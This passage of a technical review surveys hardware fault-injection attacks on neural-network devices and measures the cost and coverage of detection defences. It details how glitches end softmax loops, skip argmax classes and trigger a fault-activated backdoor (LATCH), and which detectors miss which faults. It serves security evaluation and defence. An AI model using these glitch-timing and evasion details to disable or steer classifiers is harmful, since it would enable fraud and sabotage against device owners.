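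The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used a stronger laser for the chosen bits and did not test a shuffled network. It still suggests that shuffling helps a detector that reacts to the laser itself much more than it helps one that checks for wrong weights.

An attacker needs to know the weights to choose which bits to fault, but the laser might also help reveal them. An attacker can set the top bit of one weight to 1 and compare the network's outputs with and without the fault. If they differ, the bit must have been 0. Dumont and colleagues simulated this with 500 random images on a network with 109,000 parameters, and recovered 91.9 percent of the top bits. They consider that enough to train a good substitute for the network. The method depends on knowing which weight each shot hits, so shuffling should obstruct it as well.

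### The opened chip and the trigger

Dumont and colleagues describe themselves as security evaluators. Evaluators assume the worst case, so they know the whole network, can query it without limit and have full access to the device. Under those conditions, lasers can inject precise, repeatable faults that can make a small classifier useless. The experiments don't show how much of this an outsider could do with a product bought in a shop.

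Breier and Hou call preparing the chip the main drawback of optical attacks and think it often makes them impractical outside a laboratory. The attacker must open the chip, which risks damaging it, and sometimes grind the silicon thinner. The price of the light source is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In a 2017 experiment they cite, a camera flash and an inexpensive lens were enough to skip instructions on an ATmega328P, the chip used in *DeepLaser*. The attackers still had to expose the silicon, and they were not attacking a neural network.

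The trigger is harder to judge. Both groups could edit the program to mark the exact operation they wanted to hit, which an outsider usually cannot do. But an outsider might be able to use a side channel instead. Batina and colleagues report that a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions revealed each layer of a network and, on closer inspection, each neuron's multiplications and activation function.

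Even without shuffling, the slowest run of a sigmoid in the same measurements took 25 percent longer than the fastest, while the time for ReLU varied by less than 1 percent.

None of these laser experiments used emissions in place of the trigger. If an attacker could time the laser from emissions, shuffling the neurons would hide which neuron was being computed but not necessarily when its activation function ran. The random-neuron attack simulated in *DeepLaser* requires only that timing.

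## Clock, voltage and electromagnetic glitch experiments

Clock, voltage and electromagnetic glitches are less precise than laser faults and crash the device more often. Attackers have compensated by targeting steps where a single fault corrupts the whole output, such as a loop or the final choice of a class.

### Leaving the softmax loop early

A typical program computes softmax in three steps:

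1. Set the output of every class to zero, along with a running sum.
2. Go through the classes in order. For each one, compute the exponential of its score, store it as that class's output and add it to the sum.
3. Divide every output by the sum.

Step 2 is a loop, and after each class a branch instruction sends the processor back for the next one. If a glitch makes the processor skip that branch after the first class, the program moves on to step 3 with only one output filled in. Suppose a network has three classes and gives these scores to a picture of a shoe:

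| Class | Score | Exponential | Correct output | Output after the glitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Shoe | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Bag | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | 0 |

Normally the sum is 30.19, and the shoe class has the highest output, 20.09/30.19 = 0.67. After the glitch the sum is only 2.72, so the output for shirts is 2.72/2.72 = 1 and the other outputs stay at zero. The classifier would then label any picture a shirt, whatever its scores. If the loop ended one pass later, the sum would be 22.80 and the shoe class would still have the highest output, 0.88. But the classifier would mislabel a picture of a bag, because the output for bags would still be zero.

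Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino (2022), in *Fault Injection Attacks Utilizing Waveform Pattern Matching against Neural Networks*, used a clock glitch to attack softmax on an 8-bit microcontroller. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) give the resulting accuracy as 11.2 percent. In *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, they repeated the attack on a 32-bit microcontroller. The accuracy of a small MNIST network fell from 95.88 to 16.09 percent, or to 7.77 percent excluding pictures of zeros, which the network under attack labels correctly by accident. The accuracy of three larger networks that sort colour photographs into ten classes fell from around 90 percent to between 10.0 and 10.9 percent.

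These networks gave nearly every photograph the same label, that of the first class. Their accuracy was 10 percent, the same as random guessing would give, because a tenth of the photographs belong to that class. The attacker knows in advance what the wrong label will be but cannot choose it, because it depends on the order in which the designer listed the classes. In a payment system that labels transactions "legitimate" or "fraudulent", the attack would be very useful to a fraudster if "legitimate" were listed first, but useless otherwise.

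An earlier paper from the same group, *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), compares clock and voltage glitches. Clock glitches reduced the accuracy of its MNIST network from 97.74 percent to 9.77 percent, and voltage glitches reduced it to 12.51 percent. Voltage glitches also left the device unresponsive much more often. The researchers then ended the loop at the fourth class, so that the network could only predict digits 0 to 3. With clock glitches, the network misclassified every digit from 4 to 9, while the success rate with voltage glitches was 81.52 percent.

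A classifier with two classes often has a single output, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. Lee and colleagues used the clock glitch to skip the minus sign inside this sigmoid, the same fault that Breier and colleagues had caused with a laser. The fault reverses the decision when it hits the output layer, whereas in a hidden layer it affects only one neuron among many. Accuracy at telling zeros from ones fell from 100 to 1.2 percent. For three networks that tell cats from dogs, it fell from between 90 and 96 percent to between 1.1 and 4.4 percent. A perfect reversal would have left the cat and dog networks at roughly 4 to 10 percent, so something else must have added errors, perhaps crashes before the device gave an answer.

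### Making argmax pass over a class

A program can catch the early exit from softmax by counting the loop's passes. A device that leaves out softmax does not have this weakness, but it still has to find the highest score. Argmax usually does this by keeping the best score so far and comparing each new score with it.

Malik and colleagues attacked this comparison on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure after manufacture. One clock glitch at the right comparison made the circuit skip a chosen class and pick the best of the remaining ones. In the example above, skipping the shoe class would make the circuit label the picture a bag. The attack worked 80 to 87 percent of the time for the chosen class, and the researchers reported that it caused no errors in the other classes.

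They also report that accuracy fell from 94.7 percent to between 7.7 and 14.7 percent, but the lower figures cannot be the accuracy over all images. The experiment used MNIST, whose ten classes are roughly equal in size, so even a perfect attack on one class could reduce accuracy by only about a tenth. The figures fit the accuracy on the attacked class alone, since 94.7 − 87 = 7.7 and 94.7 − 80 = 14.7. Overall accuracy would then have fallen by eight or nine percentage points, to about 86 percent.

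On this reading, the attack is less destructive but harder to notice. An attacker who glitches the device only when it classifies one particular image would barely change its accuracy over a day. If the classifier has only two classes, the attacker would also fully control the label, because a payment that isn't labelled "fraudulent" is labelled "legitimate".

Processing the classes in random order would hinder the attack on argmax more than the one on softmax. If argmax compared ten classes in random order, a glitch at a fixed moment would hit the chosen class only one time in ten. If softmax processed them in random order, an early exit after the first pass would produce a random class, which is still wrong nine times in ten. An attacker who needs a particular error would therefore have to try repeatedly, but random order would barely hinder one who wants any error.

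Fixed order also helped in a 2024 attack by Ordonez and Yang, who glitched the clock of an FPGA during a dense layer. Hommes and colleagues explain that the layer's sequential order let Ordonez and Yang steer the output towards several different classes. Lee and colleagues report a success rate of up to 93 percent for classes the attacker had specified. The softmax and argmax attacks achieve such targeted misclassification only in special cases.

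An attacker needs far more clock glitches in convolutional layers. *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection* (2020) describes an attack on nine ImageNet classifiers running on an FPGA. An attacker who knew nothing about the networks glitched 10 percent of the clock cycles used for computation and caused misclassification rates above 98 percent in eight of them. When the attacker knew the network and the input, glitching at most 1.7 percent of the cycles made ResNet50 mislabel every test image.

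This is one of the few physical measurements of how much knowledge helps an attacker, and the difference is only about sixfold. That ratio is rough because the two results cover different sets of networks. Both counts are large. In a computation of a million cycles, 1.7 percent would be 17,000 glitches, compared with a single glitch at argmax.

### Skipping one instruction inside the network

Gaine and colleagues tested whether skipping a single instruction before the output layer could do comparable damage. They fired electromagnetic pulses at a 32-bit microcontroller running their clothing classifier, and repeated part of the work with a laser. Without faults, the network labelled 77 of the 100 test images correctly, below its usual 91 percent, partly because some numbers overflowed in the software library.

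A pulse could end the loop over the first layer's 32 kernels early, much as in the softmax attack. Stopping after about half of them had little effect. Gaine and colleagues suggest two explanations: the network has more kernels than it needs, or the first kernels capture most of the useful features. The surplus of kernels seems more likely, because training does not order kernels by importance.

Stopping the layer at its first kernels reduced accuracy to about 10 percent. The network repeated the label of the previous image because the layer's old results were still in SRAM and the later layers processed them again. On a device that checks identities, an intruder could exploit this by stepping up right after an authorised person. The next inference overwrites the evidence, although the faulty run is shorter than usual. Clearing the memory between runs would prevent the attack, but shuffling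 the kernels probably would not, since nearly all of them fail to run whatever their order.

The effect depends on both the software and the network. When Gaine and colleagues simulated a similar skip in another common library, the network labelled 98 of 100 images as T-shirts.

They also disturbed the biases of the first dense layer, which has 24 neurons. Each fault replaced one neuron's bias with a different and usually much larger number. Across the four neurons they report, accuracy fell to between 26 and 41 percent with the laser and to between 35 and 56 percent with the pulses. When the first neuron's bias was corrupted, the network classified about half of the images as T-shirts. The researchers conclude that an attacker can easily force a prediction by choosing which bias to fault. Sending half of the images to one class is a strong effect, but an attacker who needs a particular label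 for a particular image would want a higher success rate.

ReLU was a poorer target here too. The injected fault made the processor skip the instruction that writes a zero, so negative values passed through unchanged. Accuracy fell only to 74 percent with the laser, as in simulation. With electromagnetic pulses it fell to 61 percent, because some pulses also set positive values to zero, which the simulation had not predicted.

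The electromagnetic pulses were generally less repeatable than the laser. Some had no effect, while others froze or restarted the board. At two points in the convolution loop, measured accuracy fell sharply because the board crashed. The electromagnetic bench cost about €30,000, compared with €100,000 for the laser bench. These prices are for a well-equipped testing laboratory, and the Neural Compute Stick experiments used a cheaper pulse generator.

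### Electromagnetic pulses on the Neural Compute Stick

Intel does not publish the internal layout of the chip in its Neural Compute Stick 2, so an attacker who knows the network may still not know how the stick runs it. The duration of an inference also varies. In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Bhasin, Jap and colleagues wanted to hit the final layer but could not tell when it ran, so they fired bursts of 50 pulses to cover the whole inference.

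Finding settings that worked took 10 million injections, and most of the faults during this search were system errors, such as a failure to load the network. Over 100 repetitions with an MNIST classifier, 21 percent of the injections caused a wrong label, 32 percent caused a system error and 47 percent had no effect. In some successful cases, values of around −2 in the first dense layer jumped to about 2,046, and one class got a probability of 1. In others, smaller changes after the second convolutional layer scrambled the probabilities. Some pulses altered about 300 values in the first layer by so little that the label did not change.

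Of the experiments in this group, these bursts come closest to an attack that is blind in time. The attackers had found a good position for the coil and received a signal when inference began, but they did not know which operation each pulse would hit. Each attempt used 50 pulses, and the device failed more often than it gave a wrong label. A detector of electromagnetic disturbances would have many more chances to react to such a burst than to a single well-timed pulse.

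Kučerák and colleagues got similar success rates from single pulses. The pulses caused lasting collapses in 18 to 31 percent of trials and also often crashed the stick. Pulses during inference crashed it in 19 percent of trials with each of the two ResNets and in 40 percent with VGG-11, while pulses before inference crashed it in 12 to 20 percent. An owner can notice a crash, but a collapsed network still returns labels without any error message.

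The attacker has little control over those labels. The researchers recorded the full outputs after 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 of them, the network gave every image the same class, but that class varied between collapses even with the same pulse settings. In the other 10, the network still used about 350 different classes, down from about 640. This kind of fault could disable a classifier but would be a poor way to get a particular payment approved.

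The position of the pulse mattered far more than its timing, which the equipment controlled only to within milliseconds. Kučerák and colleagues fired pulses at 2,750 random points around the chip before inference, and only three (about 0.1 percent) caused a clear collapse, compared with 18 to 29 percent of pulses at the chosen spot.

The researchers tested one stick, so the exact rates may differ on another. They also did not run an equally long series without pulses for comparison, but other causes are unlikely to explain the collapses because the collapses clustered at two spots on the chip.

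### One overwritten activation

A single fault can also have no noticeable effect. Hommes and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches to overwrite one byte at a time on a 32-bit microcontroller. In one series, the pulse hit a multiply-and-add instruction in the second convolutional layer and set one activation to 127, the highest value of a signed 8-bit number. This fault did not change the accuracy of an ordinary network.

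This is consistent with the damage Gaine and colleagues did with a single bias. They corrupted one of only 24 neurons in a dense layer near the output. The layer that Hommes and colleagues attacked has 24 channels, each with many activations, so one wrong value is a much smaller part of what the next layer receives.

The fault becomes dangerous in a network that already contains a backdoor. In this attack, which Hommes and colleagues call LATCH, someone alters the training data or the finished weights before the network reaches the device, so that an unusually high value at one position leads to a chosen class. The network works normally until a fault produces that value. In the tests on the chip, every successful fault caused a targeted misclassification into the chosen class.

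Injecting the fault successfully was harder. Electromagnetic pulses produced the intended value in 5.8 to 34.3 percent of attempts, depending on the network and the fault location. The success rate was 13 percent for the multiply-and-add instruction, and the first success came after a median of six attempts. Voltage glitches succeeded in 32.2 percent of attempts on an input pixel and in almost all attempts on convolutional layers.

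LATCH is more complicated than teaching a network to react to a pattern in the image, but its trigger never appears in the image, where most tools for finding backdoors look for it. Hommes and colleagues tried four tools, and none found the backdoor in the second convolutional layer of their network for colour photographs. Shuffling should hinder this attack, because the fault has to hit the computation of one particular activation. Hommes and colleagues tested a different defence, which repeats operations with random numbers and compares the results.

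### How much help the attackers had

The success rates in the table cannot be used to rank the attacks because they measure different things. Some are drops in accuracy that include crashes, while others are the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Study | Device | Injector | Faults per run | Place hit | Result | Help given to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukuda and colleagues | 8-bit microcontroller | Clock | 1 | Softmax loop | Accuracy 11.2% | Control of the clock, recorded power trace |
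| Lee and colleagues | 32-bit microcontroller | Clock | 1 | Softmax loop; output sigmoid | Accuracy 95.88% to 16.09%; 100% to 1.2% | Control of the clock, recorded power trace |
| *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* | 32-bit microcontroller | Voltage | 1 | Softmax loop | Accuracy 97.74% to 12.51% | Assumed ability to glitch at the desired point |
| Malik and colleagues | FPGA | Clock | 1 | Argmax | 80–87% for the chosen class | Control of the clock, knowledge of the hardware design |
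| *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection* | FPGA | Clock | 10% of computation cycles | Convolutional layers | Over 98% misclassified in 8 of 9 networks | Control of the clock |
| Gaine and colleagues | 32-bit microcontroller | Electromagnetic | 1 | Convolution loop; one bias | Accuracy 77% to about 10%; to 35–56% | Trigger signal from the program |
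| Bhasin and colleagues | Neural Compute Stick 2 | Electromagnetic | Burst of 50 | Whole inference | 21% wrong labels, 32% system errors | Start signal from the host computer |
| Kučerák and colleagues | Neural Compute Stick 2 | Electromagnetic | 1 | Unknown; the damage stays until reload | 18–31% lasting collapse, 12–40% crashes | Control of the host computer, sensitive spot found beforehand |
| Hommes and colleagues | 32-bit microcontroller | Electromagnetic or voltage | 1 | One pixel or activation | 6–34% electromagnetic, 32–100% voltage | Trigger signal from the program, backdoor in the network |

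Hommes and colleagues criticise the attacks on FPGAs for assuming that the attacker knows the hardware design and can alter the internal clock. Their own attack relied on signals they had added to the program. They argue that an attacker without such signals would have more trouble finding the right moment, but that the weakness would still exist.

The softmax attacks are more realistic in this respect, because the device did not have to send a signal showing which operation it was running. Lee and colleagues first recorded the chip's power use as it ran softmax. During the attack, their equipment summed the absolute differences between this recording and the live signal at each point. When the total was small enough to indicate a match, the equipment triggered the glitch.

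Pattern matching can pick the wrong moment when another part of the program produces a similar power signal. In *Practical Fault Attacks on DNN Model Using Slope-based SAD Pattern Matching*, An, Kim and colleagues (2025) reduced these false matches by also comparing whether the signal was rising or falling. In attacks on the softmax of a convolutional network, precision rose from 66.8 to 96.9 percent. An attacker who can study the device beforehand may therefore need no trigger signal, as long as the device's power use follows the same pattern each time.

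Fukuda and colleagues proposed breaking that pattern by starting softmax's running sum at a random number. Lee and colleagues think this would not stop an attacker who knows the whole implementation. Shuffling would also change the power trace, but mostly within layers, because each layer uses the previous layer's results and so their order is fixed. An attacker might therefore still recognise the start of softmax or of the first convolutional layer, and would need little more than that to make either loop exit early.

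## Measured cost and coverage of fault detection

Ganesan and colleagues describe fault detection as imperfect and high in overhead. Published measurements support this for some methods and contradict it for others. Checks on stored weights add little overhead and rarely miss an attack, but they cannot detect a skipped instruction. Methods that can detect skipped instructions either slow the network down a great deal or protect only a small part of it. Shuffling also targets transient faults such as these, so the claim is roughly right for the faults relevant to the argument for shuffling, although the two works cited for it do not show this.

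### The two works cited for the claim

In *Combined Software and Hardware Fault Injection Vulnerability Detection*, Given-Wilson, Jafri and Legay use simulation to find weak points in a program. Their software alters the program's binary file in ways a fault might, then simulates each altered version to check whether it still behaves correctly. They also fired electromagnetic pulses at a real chip to test the predicted weak points. The simulation predicted many that the pulses could not reproduce, but it missed none that the pulses revealed. It also cut the number of physical experiments needed from at least tens of thousands to 210.

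"Detection" in that title therefore means finding weaknesses, and the finished device would never run the tool. Liu and colleagues criticise such tools for flagging a high density of weak points, but this criticism is also unrelated to noticing a fault as it happens.

The other cited paper, *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021), does describe a run-time detector, but its results contradict the claim. It reports that the method detected every attack tested, raised no false alarms and added less than 1 percent to the running time. The closest support for the claim is the paper's comparison with earlier detectors. One of these, a classifier trained to spot altered weights, caught 96 percent of attacks on ResNet-20 and raised a false alarm for 12 percent of undamaged networks.

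### Hashes and checksums of the weights

HASHTAG computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, for selected layers before the network goes into use. The device recomputes the hash while the network runs and raises an alarm if the result has changed. The calculation uses a table T that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. The device goes through the weights one by one and updates the hash h with each weight x:

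h ← T[h ⊕ x]

The symbol ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If one weight changes, the hash h is different after that step and stays different, because T never turns two different inputs into the same output and the later weights are unchanged. The method therefore catches every change to a single weight in a hashed layer. If two or more weights in the layer change, the last change can restore the original hash by chance, with a probability of 1 in 256.

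To save time, the method hashes only the layers that an attacker is most likely to choose. It estimates how much the network's loss would change if a weight w switched sign, using the square of w multiplied by its gradient. It then ranks the layers by the average estimate for their five most sensitive weights.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the progressive bit search attack 50 times against each of six 8-bit networks. They counted an attack as detected if the device flagged the network, regardless of how many flipped bits it found. Hashing one to five layers, depending on the network, was enough to detect every attack. MobileNetV2, which has 53 layers, needed five hashed layers, because hashing three gave a detection rate of 96.2 percent.

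The detector caught all 50 attacks, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. The choice of attack is a bigger limitation. The researchers assume that the attacker knows which layers have a hash, but they tested the standard search, which doesn't try to avoid those layers. They also left out random flips because these do little damage, though a single random flip would often land in a layer without a hash. Hashing every layer would close both gaps but take longer.

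The hash took between 0.1 and 1.8 milliseconds on a small computer with a graphics processor, or 0.05 to 0.8 percent of inference time on the graphics processor. The paper's lowest figures, around 0.01 percent, compare the hash with inference on the much slower main processor, which took more than 20 seconds for ResNet-18. The overhead is low in both comparisons because the hash reads each weight once, while a convolutional layer reuses it many times. The relative overhead would be much higher on a microcontroller that runs mostly dense layers.

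A simpler check adds up the weights. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) divides each layer into groups and stores a checksum for every group. A plain sum can miss a pair of faults. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight from 0 to 1 lowers the weight by 128, and flipping it from 1 to 0 raises it by 128, so one flip of each kind in the same group leaves the sum unchanged.

| Change | Weights | Sum |
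|---|---|---|
| None | 5, −3, 12, 7 | 21 |
| Top bit of 5 flips | −123, −3, 12, 7 | −107 |
| Top bits of 5 and 12 flip | −123, −3, −116, 7 | −235 |
| Top bits of 5 and −3 flip | −123, 125, 12, 7 | 21 |

In the last row, the two changes cancel, so the sum is correct even though two of the four weights are badly wrong. A check based on the sum alone cannot detect these errors.

For each sum M, RADAR keeps only two bits, which record whether M/128 and M/256, rounded down, are odd or even. The first bit catches any odd number of top-bit flips, and the second catches two flips in the same direction. To deal with flips in opposite directions, the device uses a secret key to reverse the sign of some weights before adding them. If the key reverses the −3 in the example, the correct sum is 27 and the two flips change it to −229, which RADAR detects. Some other pairs of flips then cancel, but the attacker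 does not know which. RADAR also groups weights that are far apart in the layer, so several flips are less likely to land in the same group.

In 100 simulated attacks on ResNet-18, each with ten chosen bit flips, RADAR detected about 9.6 flips per attack on average. One detected flip is enough to raise an alarm, so RADAR misses a whole attack much less often than it misses a single flip. When Li and colleagues flipped the top bits of ten random weights in a layer of 512, divided into groups of 32, RADAR missed the attack about once in 100,000 tries. False alarms cannot occur while the weights and the stored checksums are intact.

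In a simulated processor, the check, which was designed for neural networks, added 1.8 percent to the running time of ResNet-18 and 5.3 percent to that of the much smaller ResNet-20. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard general-purpose way to find errors in stored or transmitted data, added about 10 percent for ResNet-18 and 27 percent for ResNet-20.

RADAR can also recover some of the lost accuracy by setting every weight in a flagged group to zero. Ten flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.2 percent, and zeroing the flagged groups raised it to 61 percent with groups of 512 weights and 66 percent with groups of 128.

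An attacker who knows about the checksum can avoid the top bits and flip the second-highest ones. Here the detector forces the attacker to use more faults, about 30 flips instead of ten for similar damage to ResNet-20. A third bit in the checksum would catch those flips too. Making only a few flips does not help an attacker avoid detection, since RADAR always detects a single top-bit flip and HASHTAG always detects any single change in a hashed layer.

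### Faults that leave the weights intact

A weight checksum misses a skipped instruction because the skip does not alter any weight. When a glitch ends the softmax loop after the first class, the hash of the weights still matches the stored one, and the device gives the wrong label without an alarm. The checksum also misses a laser fault in an activation function and a glitch that makes argmax skip a class.

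A laser fault can also go undetected if it changes a weight only while the chip is reading it. If the device reads the weight once for the calculation and again for the hash, the second reading may be correct. RADAR checks weights after they arrive in the processor's cache, a small fast memory, so the calculation and the check can use the same copy, but many microcontrollers have no cache.

Checking the program's behaviour can catch some of these faults. *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* proposes two checks for softmax. One compares the number of passes through each loop with the number of classes, and the other checks that the final outputs add up to one.

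The second check tests whether the outputs add up to one. In the earlier example with a shirt, a shoe and a bag, the glitch left outputs of 1, 0 and 0, which would pass. The protected program therefore computes each exponential again in the final step instead of reusing the stored value. After the glitch, the stored sum is still only 2.72, so the outputs become 2.72/2.72 = 1, 20.09/2.72 = 7.39 and 7.39/2.72 = 2.72. They add up to 11.1, and the device raises the alarm.

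In the experiments, these checks caught every clock and voltage glitch, and the device stopped. Accuracy without glitches stayed the same. The paper does not report the overhead, but the main extra work is one exponential per class, or ten for the ten digits, compared with about 111,000 multiplications in the simplest network tested. A practical version would probably allow a small tolerance, since rounding can make a correct total differ slightly from one.

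This check adds little overhead and fully protects against one particular attack. The researchers did not try a second glitch aimed at the check itself. The check misses faults earlier in the network, because softmax turns wrong scores into probabilities that add up to one, just as it does with correct scores. Stopping the device prevents a wrong label, but an attacker who only wants to disable the device then succeeds.

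### Computing the result twice

A more general approach is to run the whole network twice and compare the results. This roughly doubles the running time, but it can reveal a transient fault anywhere in the calculation, including a skipped instruction, unless the same error occurs in both runs. A third run lets the device take a majority vote and continue, at about three times the original running time. Repeated runs don't detect a flipped bit in a stored weight, because every run uses the same wrong weight and gives the same wrong answer. A weight hash can detect that fault, but not an error in the calculation itself.

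Ordoñez and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing DNN Accelerator Integrity via Selective and Permuted Recomputation*, tried to reduce the repeated computation needed to stop their own clock-glitch attack on the last layer of a network running on an FPGA. The glitch did most harm when it pushed the score of a wrong class close to the maximum of 127. The FPGA computes the scores in small groups, and the defence recomputes a group only if at least one of its scores reaches a threshold, such as 112 for ResNet-50. It waits a random time before recomputing, which makes it hard for the attacker to hit both calculations.

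Across three networks, this method caught 90 to 93 percent of the faults that changed the label while repeating only about 1.5 percent of the groups. An undamaged group with a high score is repeated unnecessarily but causes no false alarm, since the two results agree. If the results differ, the device keeps the value closer to zero. This raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 under attack from 11.2 to 74.1 percent, compared with 77.7 percent without faults. Running the layer three times restored accuracy to 77.7 percent.

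Ordoñez and Yang give the overhead of complete repetition as 100 percent for two runs and 200 percent for three, but these percentages refer to the last layer. In ResNet-50, that layer does about 2 million of the network's roughly 4 billion multiplications. Repeating the whole layer should therefore add far less than 100 percent to the full inference, and it would catch the faults that the selective method misses. Those could include glitches that lower the correct class's score without raising another above the threshold, which would be enough to get a fraudulent payment approved. Neither method protects earlier layers or the final argmax step.

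Hommes and colleagues worked on the opposite problem, which is to protect individual instructions deep inside the network. Simple repetition has a weakness here, because two identical pulses can cause the same error twice. Their defence, randomized self-reduction, adds a different random number to each calculation and then removes its effect. For an instruction that multiplies a by b and adds c, it uses

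ab + c = [(a + r)b + c] − rb

where r is the random number. Suppose a = 3, b = 4 and c = 5, so the correct result is 17. With r = 7 the device computes 45 − 28 = 17, and with r = 2 it computes 25 − 8 = 17. If a pulse sets a + r to zero in both calculations, the results are −23 and −3. They differ, and the device raises the alarm. With simple repetition, a pulse that set a to zero both times would give 5 twice, and the device would accept it.

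The researchers tested fault detection on a routine that copies image data. The routine reads each byte twice, adds and subtracts a different random number each time, and compares the results. It then stores the byte and reads it back as a further check. The researchers fired one pulse at the routine in each of 500 runs. The checks raised an alarm in 107 runs (21.4 percent), and no fault succeeded.

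The defence detected faults on 107 of the 500 pulses, or 21.4 percent, but this is not its detection rate because many of the other 393 pulses may have had no effect. On the unprotected routine, only 34.3 percent of the pulses produced the value the attacker wanted. If the 393 pulses did nothing, the defence caught 100 percent of the faults that occurred. With only 107 faults, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

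Two faults can defeat the method, either by causing matching errors in both calculations or by corrupting one calculation and disabling the comparison. Hommes and colleagues simulated such combinations for the multiply-and-add instruction and found eight pairs of instruction skips that got past the check. They could not try a double fault on the chip because their pulse generator recovered too slowly between pulses, but they note that faster generators exist.

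This method has by far the highest overhead of those covered here. It replaces one multiply-and-add instruction with ten instructions and doubles the number of registers needed, the processor's fastest storage, from four to eight. The researchers expect nearly the whole network to run about ten times slower, since multiply-and-add instructions take up most of its running time. Protecting only a few of them would help little against an attacker who can target an unprotected one.

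### Known test inputs and activity statistics

*Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues, 2021) proposes two detectors that check the network as a whole. One regularly runs a test image through the network and compares the 1,000 outputs with the correct ones stored on the device. Any difference means that something in the network has changed. An intact network always gives the same outputs for that image, so this detector raised no false alarms.

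In simulations with random changes to weights and biases, a single fault altered at least one output in 64 to 84 percent of cases, depending on the network, and ten faults did so in almost 100 percent. The detector caught practically every fault that changed a label, but the test seems to have compared each image with a correct run of the same image. A fault that changes an image's label must also change its outputs, so that result was almost guaranteed. In use, the test image would differ from the image the attacker targets, and a faulty weight could change the target's label without changing the test image's outputs.

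Running the test image after every inference added 99 to 100 percent to the running time. Running it once an hour would add almost nothing, but the device could then use a damaged network for up to an hour before the fault was detected. The test cannot detect a transient fault, however often it is run, because the fault is gone before the test image is processed.

The second detector examines the actual inference. It compares the share of active neurons in each layer, meaning those with an output above zero, with the average over 1,000 normal images. In AlexNet and VGG, a deviation of more than three standard deviations in one layer triggers an alarm. The detector could reveal a transient fault, although Köylü and colleagues tested it only on changes to weights and biases. It added less than 2 percent to the running time.

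The researchers report a "coverage" above 96 percent and interpret it as the chance of detecting a fault that changes the label. But coverage also includes harmless faults that the detector missed, and most of the random faults were harmless. The share of harmful faults it missed can be calculated from the other published figures. Each row below is based on 1,000 images, with the detector settings that worked best during calibration.

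| Network | Random faults | Alarm, percent of runs | Label wrong because of the faults, percent of runs | Wrong labels without an alarm, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 47 |
| AlexNet | 10 | 19.8 | 14.0 | 22 |
| VGG | 1 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 36 |
| VGG | 10 | 23.3 | 16.4 | 19 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 10 |
| GoogLeNet | 10 | 33.8 | 23.8 | 6 |

The results for single faults are rough, because each depends on only 17 to 30 wrong labels, but they show that this detector is imperfect in the sense that Ganesan and colleagues meant. It also raises more alarms when there are more faults, as their argument requires. Even so, ten faults in AlexNet went undetected in 80 percent of runs, though most of those runs still gave the right label.

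False alarms are also a practical problem. They occurred for 1.6 to 3.8 percent of normal images with the same settings, so a terminal that checks 1,000 payments a day would raise 16 to 38 false alarms. Köylü and colleagues suggest running the known test image after each alarm and ignoring the alarm if the outputs are correct. That would remove the false alarms but also dismiss every correct alarm about a transient fault.

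The detector is weakest near the end of the network, because a fault there can disturb activity in only a few later layers. Single glitches have also done the most damage there. A glitch in softmax or argmax comes after the last count of active neurons, so this detector would not detect it.

The next table compares the methods, but their detection figures measure different things. The weight checks and both detectors by Köylü and colleagues were tested with simulated faults. The softmax checks, the repeated last layer and the randomized calculation were tested with real glitches or pulses.

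| Method | Faults it can see | Detection | False alarms | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of selected layers (Javaheripi and Koushanfar) | Changed weights in those layers | 100% of attacked networks | None | 0.05–0.8% of inference time |
| Weight checksum (Li and colleagues) | Changed weights, mainly top bits | About 9.6 of 10 flips in ResNet-18 | None | 1.8–5.3% of inference time |
| Loop count and sum of outputs (*A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*) | Faults inside softmax | 100% of glitches | None reported | One exponential per class |
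| Selective repetition (Ordoñez and Yang) | Transient faults in the last layer | 90–93% of harmful faults | None | About 1.5% of the last layer |
| Randomized double computation (Hommes and colleagues) | Single transient faults in protected instructions | 107 alarms and no successful fault in 500 pulses | Not reported | Ten instructions instead of one |
| Known test image (Köylü and colleagues) | Persistent faults | 64–84% of single faults | None | 99–100% if run every time |
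| Activity statistics (Köylü and colleagues) | Faults that change how many neurons are active | 53–94% of harmful faults | 1.6–3.8% of normal images | Under 2% of inference time |

### Detection built into the chip

A chip designer can also build fault detection into the circuits. *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip made specifically for running neural networks. Its circuits verify the model with lightweight cryptographic checks, which can detect changed weights. The same circuits also detect calculation errors, presumably because a glitch strong enough to disrupt the arithmetic is likely to disrupt the check too.

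A related conference paper, *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, explains why both are necessary. An electromagnetic pulse can corrupt the model or the input while the chip reads it, or it can corrupt the results of the calculation. A weight hash covers only part of the corruption that can occur during reading.

The built-in detection increases chip area by 5.9 percent and has a negligible effect on accuracy. The abstract describes the chip's error detection as high but gives no rate, so it is unclear whether detection is imperfect. The design does show that a chip can cover both kinds of fault without being large.

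A sensor of this kind might also detect a glitch that misses its target and leaves the label unchanged. That would make it more useful than a weight hash when combined with shuffling, because an attacker aiming blindly often misses. Glitch sensors in commercial chips similarly detect the disturbance itself.

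## Repeated glitches against protected commercial chips

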